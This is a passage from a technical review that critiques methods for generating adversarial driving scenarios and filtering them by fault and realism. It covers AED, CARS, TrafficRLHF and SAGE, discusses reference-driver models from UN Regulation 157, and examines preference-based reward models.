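AED had the highest effective vulnerability rate, or tied for it, in 29 of the 36 results, although the caption of the results table states that it "consistently achieves the highest effective vulnerability rates". VDARS beat it in four, all on the roundabout. The largest margin was for rear-end crashes with RVI, where VDARS had a rate of 13.90 percent and AED 3.33 percent. On the highway, AED clearly led VDARS throughout. The claim in the text about the ablation is more careful, stating that AED outperforms or matches the reduced version in "nearly all settings".

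The design of the comparison also favours AED. VDARS trains one adversary to cause any accident the tested car is responsible for, and the table splits its successes by type, whereas AED trains a separate adversary for each type. For RVI on the roundabout with two adversaries, VDARS scored 1.67, 12.23 and 13.90 percent on the three types. If these figures come from the same episodes, its single adversary provoked an effective failure in about 28 percent of them. The three AED adversaries reached 8.33, 10.56 and 3.33 percent on their own targets. They may also have provoked faults of other types that these figures leave out, though their training discouraged it. A tester looking for faults of any type in this setting might well have done better with VDARS, the older method.

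A similar problem affects the claim that AED finds more kinds of fault. Qiu and colleagues counted the types found over three rounds of training. The most frequent type in the first round counts as 1. Each later round can add one new type, weighted by its share of that round's effective failures. For example, the total would be 2.3 if left-lane-change crashes were the most frequent type in the first round, right-lane-change crashes made up 80 percent of the second round's failures, and rear-end crashes made up half of the third round's. AED got close to the maximum of three, while VDARS usually found one or two types.

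But AED had a different target in each round, whereas VDARS used the same reward every time. The measure therefore shows that adversaries trained to find three types of failure mostly found them, which is useful but not very surprising. It also doesn't account for how rare the failures are. A type that occurs in 1 percent of episodes can add almost a full point if little else occurs in that round. The paper reports that AED approached three types in every setting, but it is hard to see how, because its adversary for left-lane-change crashes against D3QN on the roundabout never succeeded with three cars.

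When AED finds few faults, the tested car may be good or the adversary may be poor. On the roundabout, AED's rate for rear-end crashes was 3.33 percent, while VDARS got 13.90 percent against the same policy. The highway is an even clearer case, where AED provoked a right-lane-change failure from D3QN in every episode with two adversaries but in only 12.22 percent of episodes with three. A third hostile car should not make the tested car much safer, because in principle it could keep out of the way and let the other two repeat what had worked. The more likely explanation is that three cars are harder to train together.

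### The same criteria label the data and count the successes

AED includes the criteria for responsibility in the prompt from which the language model writes the reward function. It also uses them to sort the episodes that train the reward model and to determine which crashes count as effective failures in the results. Presumably a program applies them in this last step, since the rates for the two versions of AED alone would cover nearly 13,000 episodes.

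The rise to 88.89 percent shows that the adversary learned to produce crashes that meet the criteria, but not that a person watching those crashes would blame the tested car. Suppose a crash counts as the tested car's fault whenever that car was changing lanes just before the impact. An adversary could wait until the tested car had committed to an empty gap and then accelerate into the gap. The sorting would put this crash among the effective ones, the reward model would learn to score such crashes highly, and the adversary would produce more of them. The results would record an improvement, and nothing in this loop could reveal the error.

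Checking for it would take fairly little work. Someone who had not seen the labels could watch perhaps a hundred crashes from the final adversary, along with some that the criteria rejected, and judge whether the tested car was at fault in each. Qiu and colleagues had a person watch videos to choose the reward function, but their results do not include a comparison of the final labels with human judgments.

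They also report no held-out accuracy, calibration figure or threshold for the reward model. In the worked case, they show that the model gave higher rewards to left-lane-change crashes than to unintended accidents. The difference is in the right direction, but without an error rate it is little evidence of how well the model scores the unusual crashes on which a filter is most likely to fail.

The missing threshold is easier to understand, because a penalty can work without one. But without a threshold, nobody could use AED's reward model as published to accept or reject recorded crashes. The evidence for the model is indirect, in that adversaries trained with it usually did better.

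Held-out accuracy would have helped, but it would not have been enough. With pairs of this kind, it estimates the chance that a random effective crash outscores a random unwanted one. With the same 110 effective and 190 other episodes, if ten ambushes scored above everything else and the rest of the order were perfect, the model would still get 94.7 percent of pairs right. But its ten highest scores would all be mistakes, and those scores matter most for an adversary that seeks out high scores.

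### Why use pairs when the labels are yes or no?

Sorting labels each episode by whether it is both effective and of the intended type. It seems roundabout to turn these labels into pairs and train a model on them, which produces a score with no threshold. For filtering recorded crashes, this would be pointless, because the criteria can sort new crashes directly and a network that learned from them can at best match their results.

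The reward model assigns a reward to every step of an episode and adds the rewards up, whereas the sorting criteria classify the episode only after it ends. With the criteria alone, an adversary that has steered and braked through, say, 40 steps learns whether the crash counted, but not which of its actions made the difference. If positions that leave the tested car room for a mistaken lane change keep appearing in effective episodes, the reward model can learn to reward the adversary for reaching them, well before the crash.

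However, the comparisons do not determine how to divide the total among the steps. A total of 2.0 over 20 steps could be 0.1 at every step, or 2.0 at the last step and 0 at the others, and the loss would be the same. The per-step reward helps only if the network finds features of the early steps that lead to effective crashes.

Pairs are not even necessary for this. A developer could keep the same network, with its sum over steps, and fit it to the yes-or-no labels:

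$$P(\text{effective}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_t \hat r(o_t,a_t))}}$$

Here b is a constant that the network learns together with the step rewards. The adversary would get its per-step reward as before, and the developer would also get a threshold, since the probability crosses one half where b plus the sum of the step rewards crosses zero. In the pairwise loss b would cancel out, so converting labels to pairs discards the most important information for a filter, which is where to set the threshold.

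One argument for pairs is that they work well for rare events. If only six of 180 episodes are effective, a classifier can be right 97 percent of the time by labeling every episode ineffective. But every pair has exactly one winner, so the network has to learn what separates the groups. Developers can get much the same effect by giving the rare label more weight. The learned constant b also depends on the mix of episodes, which changes as the adversary improves. A threshold from a batch with 37 percent effective crashes may be wrong for one with 89 percent, so it would need checking again after training.

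The experiment leaves this question open because it compares the learned score only with having no learned score. Two more baselines would help. One would reward the adversary directly at the end of each episode according to the sorting criteria, and the other would use the classifier above. If the direct reward did as well as AED, the reward model would be unnecessary. If the classifier did as well, the benefit would come from having a reward at each step and wouldn't depend on learning from pairs.

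### Fault does not add up step by step

A sum over steps is a reasonable score for a robot that should run forwards, because each metre counts the same whenever the robot covers it. Responsibility for a crash is different because it depends on which events caused which.

Suppose the tested car pulls out into an occupied lane and hits the car there. In a second episode it pulls out the same way, but the other driver brakes in time to avoid a crash. Ten seconds later, while the tested car is keeping its lane, an adversary rams it from the side. The tested car caused the first crash but not the second. If the reward model gives 2.0 for pulling out dangerously and −1.5 for getting rammed, the second episode scores 0.5 in total. The same crash without the earlier mistake would score −1.5, so the mistake raises the score even though it had nothing to do with the crash.

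The network could avoid this by ignoring the dangerous manoeuvre and scoring only the final step, where a car moving sideways into its neighbour looks different from a car that gets hit while driving straight. But the adversary would then again get a single reward at the end, which removes the main reason for having a reward model. The last frame also may not show which car moved first if two cars have drifted into the same lane from opposite sides.

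Fault also depends on what the tested car could have done instead. The car may look careless in a crash it could not have avoided at that speed and distance, or look caught by surprise when it had two seconds to brake. A per-step network can account for part of this because its observations can include distances and speeds, but it has to learn from examples what braking would have achieved. Methods that compare the tested car with a reference driver calculate it.

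Even when the network detects a failure to brake, the summed score depends on how long the mistake lasts as well as how serious it is. At 0.1 per step, a car that ignores a visible obstacle for 30 steps scores 3.0, while one that ignores it only for the five steps in which braking would have worked scores 0.5. Most people would not consider the first car six times as much to blame.

Episode length can also mislead the model. Crashes end episodes at different times, and an ambush may come sooner than a crash that requires the tested car to start a lane change. Suppose effective episodes last 12 steps on average and ambushes last 5. A network that gives every step 0.5, whatever happens in it, would typically score the effective episode 3.5 higher and give the right answer a probability of 97 percent. It would have learned nothing about fault, and the adversary could raise its score by delaying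 the crash. Held-out accuracy would not reveal the problem, because new episodes from the same adversary would show the same pattern. A developer can test for this by checking how well length alone predicts the labels, or by training on pairs of equal length.

### Reward models that read the whole episode

Learning from preferences does not itself impose these limits. The Bradley-Terry model needs one score per episode, however the network computes it. Reward models for chatbots commonly process the whole reply before scoring it, and several researchers have done something similar for sequences of actions.

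Preference Transformer, by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), uses the type of network behind most language models. The reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it, and the network learns how much weight each step gets in the total. It could in principle give a dangerous lane change a lot of weight if a crash follows from it and almost none if the danger passes. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) trained networks with a memory on labels for whole episodes instead of comparisons between pairs, an approach that would suit AED's sorted data fairly well.

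These models make the adversary harder to train. If the reward depends on earlier events, the same action in the same traffic can be rewarded in one episode and not in another, so an adversary that observes only the present traffic may need a memory as well. A more flexible network is also more likely to overfit a dataset as small as a few hundred sorted crashes. The first problem does not arise when the model is used only to filter recorded crashes, because no adversary has to learn from the score and there is no reason to divide it into steps.

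A model that read the whole episode could represent the order of events, but it would still learn fault from its labels. If the labeling criteria blame the tested car for every crash during a lane change, a better network will learn that rule more exactly.

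## Fault decided by a reference driver instead of a learned score

A tester can also decide fault without learning a score. The simulator replays the crash with the other car moving exactly as before, but with a model of a careful and competent driver controlling the tested car. If this reference driver avoids the crash, the tested car was at fault; otherwise, the crash does not count as an effective failure. The result is a yes or no for each crash, so the tester doesn't need to set a score threshold.

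The verdict then depends on how well the reference driver drives. If it drives too well, the tested car gets blamed for crashes no person could have prevented, and if it drives too poorly, the test misses real faults.

### The standard in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway lane without constant human supervision. It came into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the amended text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) allows up to 130 km/h.

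No car can avoid every crash, so the regulation has to separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones. When a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

TTC, the time to collision, is how long the cars would take to touch at their current speeds, and v_rel is the difference between those speeds. The fraction allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take effect. The formula applies when the intruding car's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking, provided its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the limit is about 1.5 seconds, or a gap of 21 metres.

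The regulation also has a broader standard, which is what "a competent and careful human driver" could do to minimise the risks. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) explains that an annex offers two computer models of such a driver as guidance on which crashes are preventable.

### Three reference drivers

One of these models comes from the Japanese car industry. It does not respond to another car that stays within 0.375 m of the middle of its own lane. Once the car moves further out, the model allows 1.15 seconds for risk perception and reaction, then brakes hard, but only if the time to collision is under two seconds.

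The regulation's other model is the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM). Mattas, Albano and colleagues developed it at the European Commission's research centre (*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, 2022). The FSM predicts whether the other car will cross its path, rates the danger from 0 to 1, and brakes in proportion.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Intel and Mobileye, separate from the regulation. It defines a safe distance ahead and another to the side, and requires the car to respond only when both gaps are too small. The distance ahead allows for the car behind accelerating during its reaction time while the car in front brakes as hard as it can.

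Suppose the tested car is travelling at 108 km/h when a car travelling at 72 km/h starts to move into its lane. The gaps below follow from the published formulas, with the regulation's settings for the FSM and those of Mattas and colleagues for RSS. They assume that each model's conditions for sideways movement are also met.

| Reference driver | Largest gap at which it brakes | Hardest braking |
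|---|---|---|
| Japanese model | 20 m | 7.6 m/s² |
| RSS | 77 m | 7.6 m/s² |
| FSM | 110 m, gently at first | 6 m/s² |

The FSM's sideways condition is easy to meet at long range. At 110 metres, the other car meets it if it is 1.6 metres to the side and drifting over at 15 cm per second.

Mattas and colleagues simulated cut-ins at many speeds and distances. The FSM and RSS avoided crashes when the other car started far ahead and moved over slowly, because they braked early, whereas the Japanese model braked only in an emergency. But early braking can also cause a crash. When a much slower car started close by and drifted over slowly, the tested car could have got past at constant speed, but the RSS driver braked and collided with the slower car.

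Olleja and colleagues compared the regulation's two models with real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes recorded on American roads, in which a driver had braked for a car cutting in, and replayed them with each model in control. The Japanese model did not brake at all in four events, none of which ended in a crash. In the other 34, it braked later than the human driver 27 times, with a median delay of half a second, and crashed three times. The FSM never crashed. It braked before the human driver in 28 of the 38 events, and in one event it braked for a car two lanes away.

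Olleja and colleagues believe that the people in these recordings were average drivers or slightly worse, so a careful driver should have done at least as well. As a filter, the Japanese model would therefore produce false rejects, because the tested car would be excused for crashes that ordinary people avoid. The FSM may produce false accepts, because it can slow down for a slight drift that a careful person would ignore. If that lets it escape a sudden cut-in seconds later, the tested car is blamed for not doing the same.

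### A responsibility rule in the reward

Researchers were using such rules to steer adversaries before the regulation existed. Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to find the most likely ways for a system to fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, where the adversary controlled the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. In most of the collisions the adversary found, the car was not at fault. In one typical example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car.

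Corso and colleagues then changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had broken the RSS rules in more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. In every collision found with this reward, the car behaved improperly at some point, and in most it did so for over a quarter of the episode. They warn that the RSS settings affect which failures the adversary finds.

Their test checks whether the car followed the rules, not whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash. It also needs a threshold for the fraction of time the car breaks the rules, and that fraction depends on the length of the episode. A car that follows the rules for 19 seconds and breaks them for one has broken them only 5 percent of the time, even if that one second caused the crash.

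### How CARS finds crashes and assigns fault

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) combined a learned adversary with the replay test in a method called CARS. At every step, a classifier scores each surrounding car on 13 features, such as its distance, heading and closing speed. The car with the highest score at the start becomes the adversary. Another car replaces it only after scoring highest for five steps in a row (half a second). The adversary was replaced in 12 to 16 percent of the simulations.

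A diffusion model, a network that generates data by gradually removing noise, produces the adversary's motion two seconds at a time. It first learns from recorded traffic in Boston and Singapore. At each step it predicts a mixture of eight bell-shaped distributions, so it can represent several plausible manoeuvres without averaging them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to cause collisions. The adversary earns reward for closing in on the tested car, from ahead or behind and from the side, and gets a bonus for hitting it and a small penalty for each step it takes.

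Xiao and colleagues describe CARS as optimising for crashes that are the tested car's fault, but the reward they give has no term for fault. The replay only filters crashes after they happen, so the adversary in CARS, unlike the one in AED, cannot learn to exploit errors in the replay's verdicts.

On the Boston and Singapore data, CARS produced 408 crashes, of which the FSM avoided 88.7 percent, the Japanese model 79.7 percent and RSS 97.1 percent. Xiao and colleagues compared CARS with three other generators. STRIVE and SafeSim use learned models of traffic, while Bezier-CAT steers a car along a curve to intercept the tested car. They also tested a version of CARS with a single distribution in place of the mixture, and ran CARS on recordings from Chinese highways and a German roundabout without retraining the adversary. All rows in the table except the last two use the Boston and Singapore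 data. The crash counts other than 408 are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method or setting | Crashes | Avoided by FSM (%) | By Japanese model (%) | By RSS (%) | Physically implausible steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | about 411 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 36.39 |
| SafeSim | 29 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 12.94 |
| Bezier-CAT | about 573 | 21.1 | 36.4 | 15.0 | 73.08 |
| CARS, single distribution | 62 | 45.2 | 35.5 | 53.2 | 27.40 |
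| CARS | 408 | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 | 0.04 |
| CARS, Chinese highways | 470 | 76.4 | 63.8 | 80.9 | 0.00 |
| CARS, German roundabout | 927 | 57.5 | 52.0 | 70.7 | 2.32 |

The reward ignores fault, so the high share of avoidable crashes probably comes from the adversary still driving much like ordinary traffic, which gives a careful driver time to react. The single-distribution version supports this explanation, because its motion was far less plausible and the FSM avoided only about half as large a share of its crashes. SafeSim's figure comes from only 29 crashes, so it could be off by nearly 20 points either way by chance, but even then it would be well below the figure for CARS.

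The 88.7 percent for CARS is also not comparable with AED's best result of 88.89 percent, because it is a share of crashes, while AED's figure is a share of all simulated episodes. An adversary that crashed once in a thousand episodes could still score 100 percent on the CARS measure.

### One crash in four depends on the choice of driver

All three reference drivers avoided 73.8 percent of the 408 crashes, and all three failed to avoid 2.2 percent. In the remaining 24 percent, or 98 crashes, the tested car is at fault according to at least one reference driver and blameless according to another.

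Judging by the published percentages, the regulation's own two models, the FSM and the Japanese model, must have given different results on about 80 crashes, or one in five. In roughly 60 of these, the FSM avoided the crash and the Japanese model did not, and in roughly 20, the Japanese model avoided it and the FSM did not. These estimates leave little room for doubt because RSS failed to avoid only 12 crashes, including the nine that none of the three models avoided.

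A reward model trained on the FSM's verdicts that reproduced them perfectly would have a held-out accuracy of 100 percent, but it would still be wrong about one crash in five by the Japanese model's standard. Moving the threshold would not solve this, because each model avoided some crashes that the other did not. A higher threshold would excuse more of the crashes that only the FSM avoided, but it would not correct the verdicts on those that only the Japanese model avoided.

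A fixed correction would not work either, because the models' ranking changes with the set of crashes. Of the three models, RSS avoided the largest share of the crashes from CARS but the smallest share of those from Bezier-CAT. Developers who train a filter on a rule's labels therefore need to report which rule they used, and preferably how the result changes under another. Xiao and colleagues report results for all three models.

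### Where a braking-only driver goes wrong

The share of crashes that the FSM avoided fell to 76.4 percent on the Chinese highways and 57.5 percent at the German roundabout. One possible reason is that the adversary, which had trained on city streets, caused more unavoidable crashes in these settings. The other is that a careful driver could have avoided some of the crashes by steering, but the reference drivers can only brake. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a crash at a roundabout, where cars approach from the side. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations, so some of the remaining 42.5 percent of roundabout crashes may have been avoidable.

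They also show that the share of crashes the FSM avoids is a lower bound on the share that are preventable. Any crash the FSM avoids by braking is preventable, and steering could only add to the total. This is correct, but "preventable" here means only that some way of controlling the car would have avoided the crash. A careful person might not have found it, particularly as the FSM tends to brake earlier than people do.

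The replay also keeps the tested car on its original path and changes only its speed. This is a serious problem for the lane-change crashes that AED searched for. If the tested car steers into a car right beside it, the reference driver follows the same path into the same car. The FSM brakes only for cars ahead, so it would not slow down, and the test would miss an obvious fault.

Another simplification biases the verdict against the tested car. The adversary in the replay repeats its recorded movements even if the reference driver has slowed down, so the adversary may drive through the spot where the tested car had been and hit nothing. An adversary that could react might have followed the reference driver and hit it anyway, and the crash would then have counted as unavoidable.

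### Where a learned score could still help

A learned score would be most useful for crashes that the reference drivers cannot judge. People can compare two roundabout crashes and pick the one in which the tested car was more to blame, considering whether it could have steered away. They can also compare crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, for which Xiao and colleagues say testers would need different rules.

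The case for a learned score is weaker in ordinary braking conflicts. A learned score can express degrees of blame, but that is little advantage there because the FSM's braking already provides a scale. By that scale, 129 of the 362 crashes the FSM avoided were easy to avoid, 207 were medium and 26 were hard. Failing to avoid an easy one is presumably the worse fault. A learned score could still reward an adversary at every step, which a replay cannot do.

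A tester could also combine the two approaches by accepting the verdict in the 310 crashes on which the three reference drivers agreed and having people judge the other 98. The tester could then train a reward model on those judgments for the disputed cases, though 98 crashes from one generator would be a small training set. Some of the 310 would also have to be checked, since none of the three models can steer.

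No published study appears to compare a learned blame score with a reference driver on the same crashes. Qiu and colleagues did not replay AED's crashes with a careful driver, and Xiao and colleagues did not test a learned score or ask people who was at fault. In such a comparison, agreement between the two methods would not show that either was right, because a reward model trained on the FSM's outputs would agree with the FSM by design. The comparison would also need fault judgments from people who had seen neither method's results.

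## Traffic simulation: removing unrealistic scenarios

A crash can also be useless to a tester because the traffic that led to it could not occur on a road. A generator that searches only for collisions may make a car spin on the spot or drive through a building to reach the tested car. The tester then needs a filter for realism, and realism is about as hard to define in rules as blame. People quickly notice when a car moves oddly, but the reason may be its turning speed, its timing or the gap it moved into.

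Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, trained a reward model on such judgments. Their method, TrafficRLHF, uses the model's scores to fine-tune programs that generate traffic, so that they produce fewer unrealistic scenarios. It doesn't discard finished scenarios. The main generator was CTG, a diffusion model that users can steer towards a goal, such as avoiding collisions or reaching a given point.

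### How one choice becomes several pairs

Cao and colleagues took 500 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and used CTG to generate five scenarios starting from each one. For each scene, judges watched the five videos and picked the most realistic, or answered that none looked realistic.

If a judge picks scenario C, the program records that C beat A, B, D and E, so one choice yields four pairs. If the judge rejects all five, the recorded drive counts as beating each of them, which presumably makes five pairs. The 500 choices therefore give between 2,000 and 2,500 pairs.

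The Bradley-Terry model extends naturally to a choice among five:

$$P(C\ \text{is chosen}) = \frac{e^{s_C}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}+e^{s_E}}$$

This formula gives the same odds of choosing C over A as a direct comparison does, so splitting the choice into pairs does not bias the scores. But as in AED, the pairs contain no more information than the judgments they come from, and one careless choice adds four wrong labels.

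Using the recorded drive as a winner causes a different problem, because the network can get those pairs right by detecting any trace of the generator, even one that no person would notice. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, tested an extreme version in which recorded drives were the only winners. The model trained on these pairs ordered generated scenarios correctly only 52 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a model trained on pairs of generated scenarios ranked by their distance from the recording. That distance also defined the correct order, which favours the second model. But the second model also did better on a separate traffic benchmark, where its realism score rose from 0.721 to 0.739 while the other model's fell to 0.720. Cao and colleagues do not report how often their judges rejected all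 five scenarios, so it is unclear how much this problem affected TrafficRLHF.

The judges' original answers could also have helped to set a threshold, which the pairs cannot do. A judge picked a scenario only if it seemed acceptably realistic, and otherwise rejected all five by answering "none".

### Averaging the score over the sequence

The reward model scores each step of a scenario and averages the scores. Cao and colleagues wanted one model that could score traffic from several generators, whose scenarios may differ in length. With an average, adding a constant to every step's score raises all scenarios by the same amount, which gives longer scenarios no advantage. AED sums the step scores, so the same constant would raise longer scenarios more than shorter ones.

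However, a brief fault has little effect on the average score of a long drive, because the network's last layer keeps each step's score between −1 and 1. Suppose a car drives plausibly for 99 steps, each scoring 0.5, and passes through a lorry in one step that scores −1. The average is 0.485, higher than that of a slightly jerky but possible drive that scores 0.48 at every step. To avoid this, the network would have to lower the scores of other steps in the first drive as well.

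The limits also cap the model's confidence. Two averages can differ by at most 2, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.88. Even if one scenario is physically impossible, the model must assign at least a 12 percent chance that a judge finds it more realistic than the other.

### A hundred held-out judgments

To check the reward model, Cao and colleagues trained it on up to 400 of the judgments and kept 100 for validation. As they added training data, accuracy soon levelled off but varied more. They suspected overfitting, because nuScenes is fairly small, and used the model trained on 200 samples.

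That explanation is doubtful, because a network usually overfits less when it has more data. Tian and Goel found that training on too few comparisons made their traffic generator less realistic, and that adding more comparisons solved the problem. They trained a generator directly, though, so their result may not apply to a reward model.

The test set is also small, at 100 judgments. If the true accuracy is 80 percent, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which could hide a real difference between training on 200 and on 400 samples. Cao and colleagues do not report how often two judges picked the same scenario, which would help interpret the accuracy, since a model can hardly predict people's choices more often than the judges agree with each other.

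### Results for three traffic generators

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned each generator using both the learned score and its original objective, so that it would not improve the score at the expense of its main task. They then tested the generators on 100 new scenes.

The failure rate in the table is the average share of vehicles in a scene that collide or leave the road. Realism deviation measures how far forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) differ from those in recorded driving. Lower values are better for both measures.

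| Generator and steering goal | Failure rate, before and after | Realism deviation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CTG, no collision | 0.271 → 0.054 | 0.569 → 0.376 |
| CTG, stay on the road | 0.455 → 0.214 | 0.501 → 0.392 |
| CTG, target speed | 0.179 → 0.156 | 0.855 → 0.732 |
| CTG, speed limit | 0.165 → 0.152 | 0.359 → 0.361 |
| CTG, reach a goal point | 0.387 → 0.341 | 0.564 → 0.734 |
| BITS | 0.314 → 0.23 | 1.220 → 0.83 |
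| TrafficGen | 0.39 → 0.22 | 1.683 → 1.173 |

The claim that TrafficRLHF reduces failures by "up to 80%" comes from the first row. CTG had generated the scenarios for the judges in that same setting, so the reward model was applied to scenarios similar to its training data. In the other rows, failures fell by 8 to 53 percent.

Realism got clearly worse when CTG had to steer vehicles to a goal point. Cao and colleagues suggest that the steering overpowered the reward model. CTG had the same goal points before fine-tuning, when its deviation was lower, so the damage must come from combining steering with fine-tuning. Steering can also reduce realism by itself. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization-Enhanced Multi-Guided Diffusion Model for Traffic Scenario Generation* that forcing a generator to follow rules or preferences can pull it away from real traffic.

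### Why the fall in reward cost is weak evidence

Cao and colleagues also report a "reward cost", which is the reward model's score for the traffic. For CTG it fell from 13.21 to 3.7. Fine-tuning adjusted CTG to improve this same score, so the fall shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the traffic became more realistic. The cost would also have fallen if CTG had learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model. The paper does not explain the scale either, since an average of numbers between −1 and 1 cannot reach 13.

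Failure rate and realism deviation are better evidence because neither uses the reward model. Both improved for all three generators in the no-collision comparison, which suggests that the reward model's score reflects some aspect of realism. But these measures cover only part of realism. A driver who slows gently for no reason would hardly affect either one, though a person might find the behaviour strange. Showing new judges scenarios from before and after fine-tuning would be an obvious check, but Cao and colleagues report no such test.

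The results also suggest that reward cost may be unreliable for comparing generators. Before fine-tuning, BITS had a better reward cost than CTG (12.4 versus 13.21), but it had more failures and more than twice the realism deviation. The judges had compared CTG's scenarios only with each other or with a recording, always from the same starting point, so their answers did not determine how a BITS scenario should score against one from CTG.

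### SAGE: pairs from a formula and no separate reward model

Later projects have often not used human judges. For example, *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a traffic model with a reward for matching recorded traffic. SAGE, which generates dangerous scenarios with an adjustable balance between danger and realism, still uses pairwise preferences, but a program produces them.

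In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues started from a network trained to predict vehicles' movements from recorded traffic. For each of 370 recorded scenes, the network generated 32 paths for one car, the adversary. A path counted as infeasible if the car crossed the edge of the road or hit a background vehicle. Any feasible path ranked above any infeasible one, however dangerous or smooth the infeasible path was.

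Between two feasible paths, the program preferred the one with the higher value of

$$R = w_{\text{adv}} R_{\text{adv}} - w_{\text{real}} P_{\text{real}}$$

The danger term R_adv is higher for earlier collisions and can approach 10, while a near miss scores at most 1. The penalty P_real covers harsh acceleration, fast turning and spinning on the spot. The two weights set the balance between danger and realism.

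The program formed a pair only if the two values differed by more than 0.2. For example, suppose the cars' centres come within 5 metres of each other in one near miss and 6 metres in another, and both are equally smooth. With a danger weight of 0.9, their danger terms contribute 0.33 and 0.27, a difference of only 0.06, so the program would not pair them. When Nie and colleagues removed this 0.2 margin, they got the worst training results of all the settings they tried.

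They then trained the generator on the pairs directly, using direct preference optimisation. This method keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with

$$s(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}$$

Here π_θ(τ) is the probability that the generator in training gives to path τ, and π_ref(τ) is the probability it gave before fine-tuning. A path's score therefore measures how much more likely training has made it. Training raises the winner's score above the loser's by making the generator produce the winner more often relative to the loser, so no separate reward model is needed. With β set to 0.05, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's widens the score gap by only 0.07, which raises the predicted chance of the correct answer from 50 to 51.7 percent. Because β is so small, the loss keeps favouring further changes until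 the generator behaves very differently from how it did originally.

The danger term assumes that the tested car follows a known path, but a real driver would react. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tests a similar shortcut in a later method, ADV-0. ADV-0's formula compared candidate attacks with the tested car's recent paths. When checked against 12,800 full simulations in which the car could react, the formula ordered 80 percent of pairs of attacks correctly, which is useful for training but leaves one label in five wrong.

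### How realistic SAGE's scenarios are

The table shows results against a car that repeats its recorded drive. CAT uses the same pretrained network and picks the path most likely to cause a collision, AdvTrajOpt adjusts paths by optimisation, and the rule-based method draws a curve into the tested car's path. Lower values are better for every measure except attack success.

| Method | Attack success (%) | Unnatural behaviour | Harsh movement | Line crossing | Distance from recorded speeds |
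|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 100.00 | 2.798 | 5.614 | 7.724 | 8.546 |
| CAT | 94.85 | 8.941 | 3.143 | 9.078 | 7.233 |
| AdvTrajOpt | 70.46 | 4.500 | 2.775 | 10.16 | 6.177 |
| SAGE, danger weight 0 | 16.26 | 0.332 | 1.998 | 0.948 | 9.313 |
| SAGE, danger weight 0.5 | 50.41 | 0.483 | 2.064 | 0.949 | 8.471 |
| SAGE, danger weight 1 | 76.15 | 1.429 | 2.479 | 1.084 | 8.088 |

At full strength, SAGE caused fewer collisions than CAT but had much lower penalties. When the driver was trained by reinforcement learning and could react, the gap in attack success narrowed to about two percentage points, with SAGE at 28.42 percent and CAT at 30.33 percent.

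The penalties for behaviour and movement have the same weakness as Cao's reward cost, because SAGE was trained on them. They also measure smoothness more than resemblance to real driving. With the published settings, the lowest possible movement penalty is about 1.87, and both a parked car and a car driving straight at constant speed get it. SAGE's mildest setting comes close to that minimum.

The last column doesn't depend on the training formula, and SAGE does worse on it than CAT and AdvTrajOpt at every setting. Nie and colleagues suggest that SAGE finds coherent but rare events, which would differ from ordinary traffic. That may be true at full strength, but the distance is largest at a danger weight of zero, where SAGE causes the fewest collisions, so rare dangerous events are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

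In SAGE, a path is feasible if the adversary can drive it, even if the tested car cannot escape. The formula favours early collisions partly because they are harder to avoid, so a realistic scenario may still need a filter for responsibility. Newer methods build this in. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes preference pairs based on whether an expert driver can resolve each scenario, and *SaFeR* (2026) sets an explicit boundary meant to exclude unavoidable collisions.

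### Should physical impossibility be a hard test?

Nie and colleagues argue that a path through a building is invalid, not merely less preferable, and so should not enter a weighted sum. They are right, because in a weighted sum a severe enough collision can outweigh any fixed penalty for driving through a wall. TrafficRLHF's averaged score has a similar weakness, since 99 plausible steps can offset an impossible one.

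The experimental support is more modest. SAGE's line-crossing penalty was 11.65 without any map rule, 1.49 with a weighted map penalty, and 1.08 with the feasibility rule, so most of the improvement came from including the map at all. The weighted version also had a slightly higher attack success rate, 78.05 against 76.15 percent, and a different weight might have narrowed the remaining gap in line-crossing penalty.

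The feasibility rule also doesn't guarantee feasible paths. It determines which path wins a pair, but the generator only learns to make infeasible paths less likely. The share of feasible paths reached nearly 90 percent, so about one in ten still failed the test. A tester who wants a hard limit has to run the test on the finished scenarios and discard those that fail. This would take little extra work, because the program for the test already exists.

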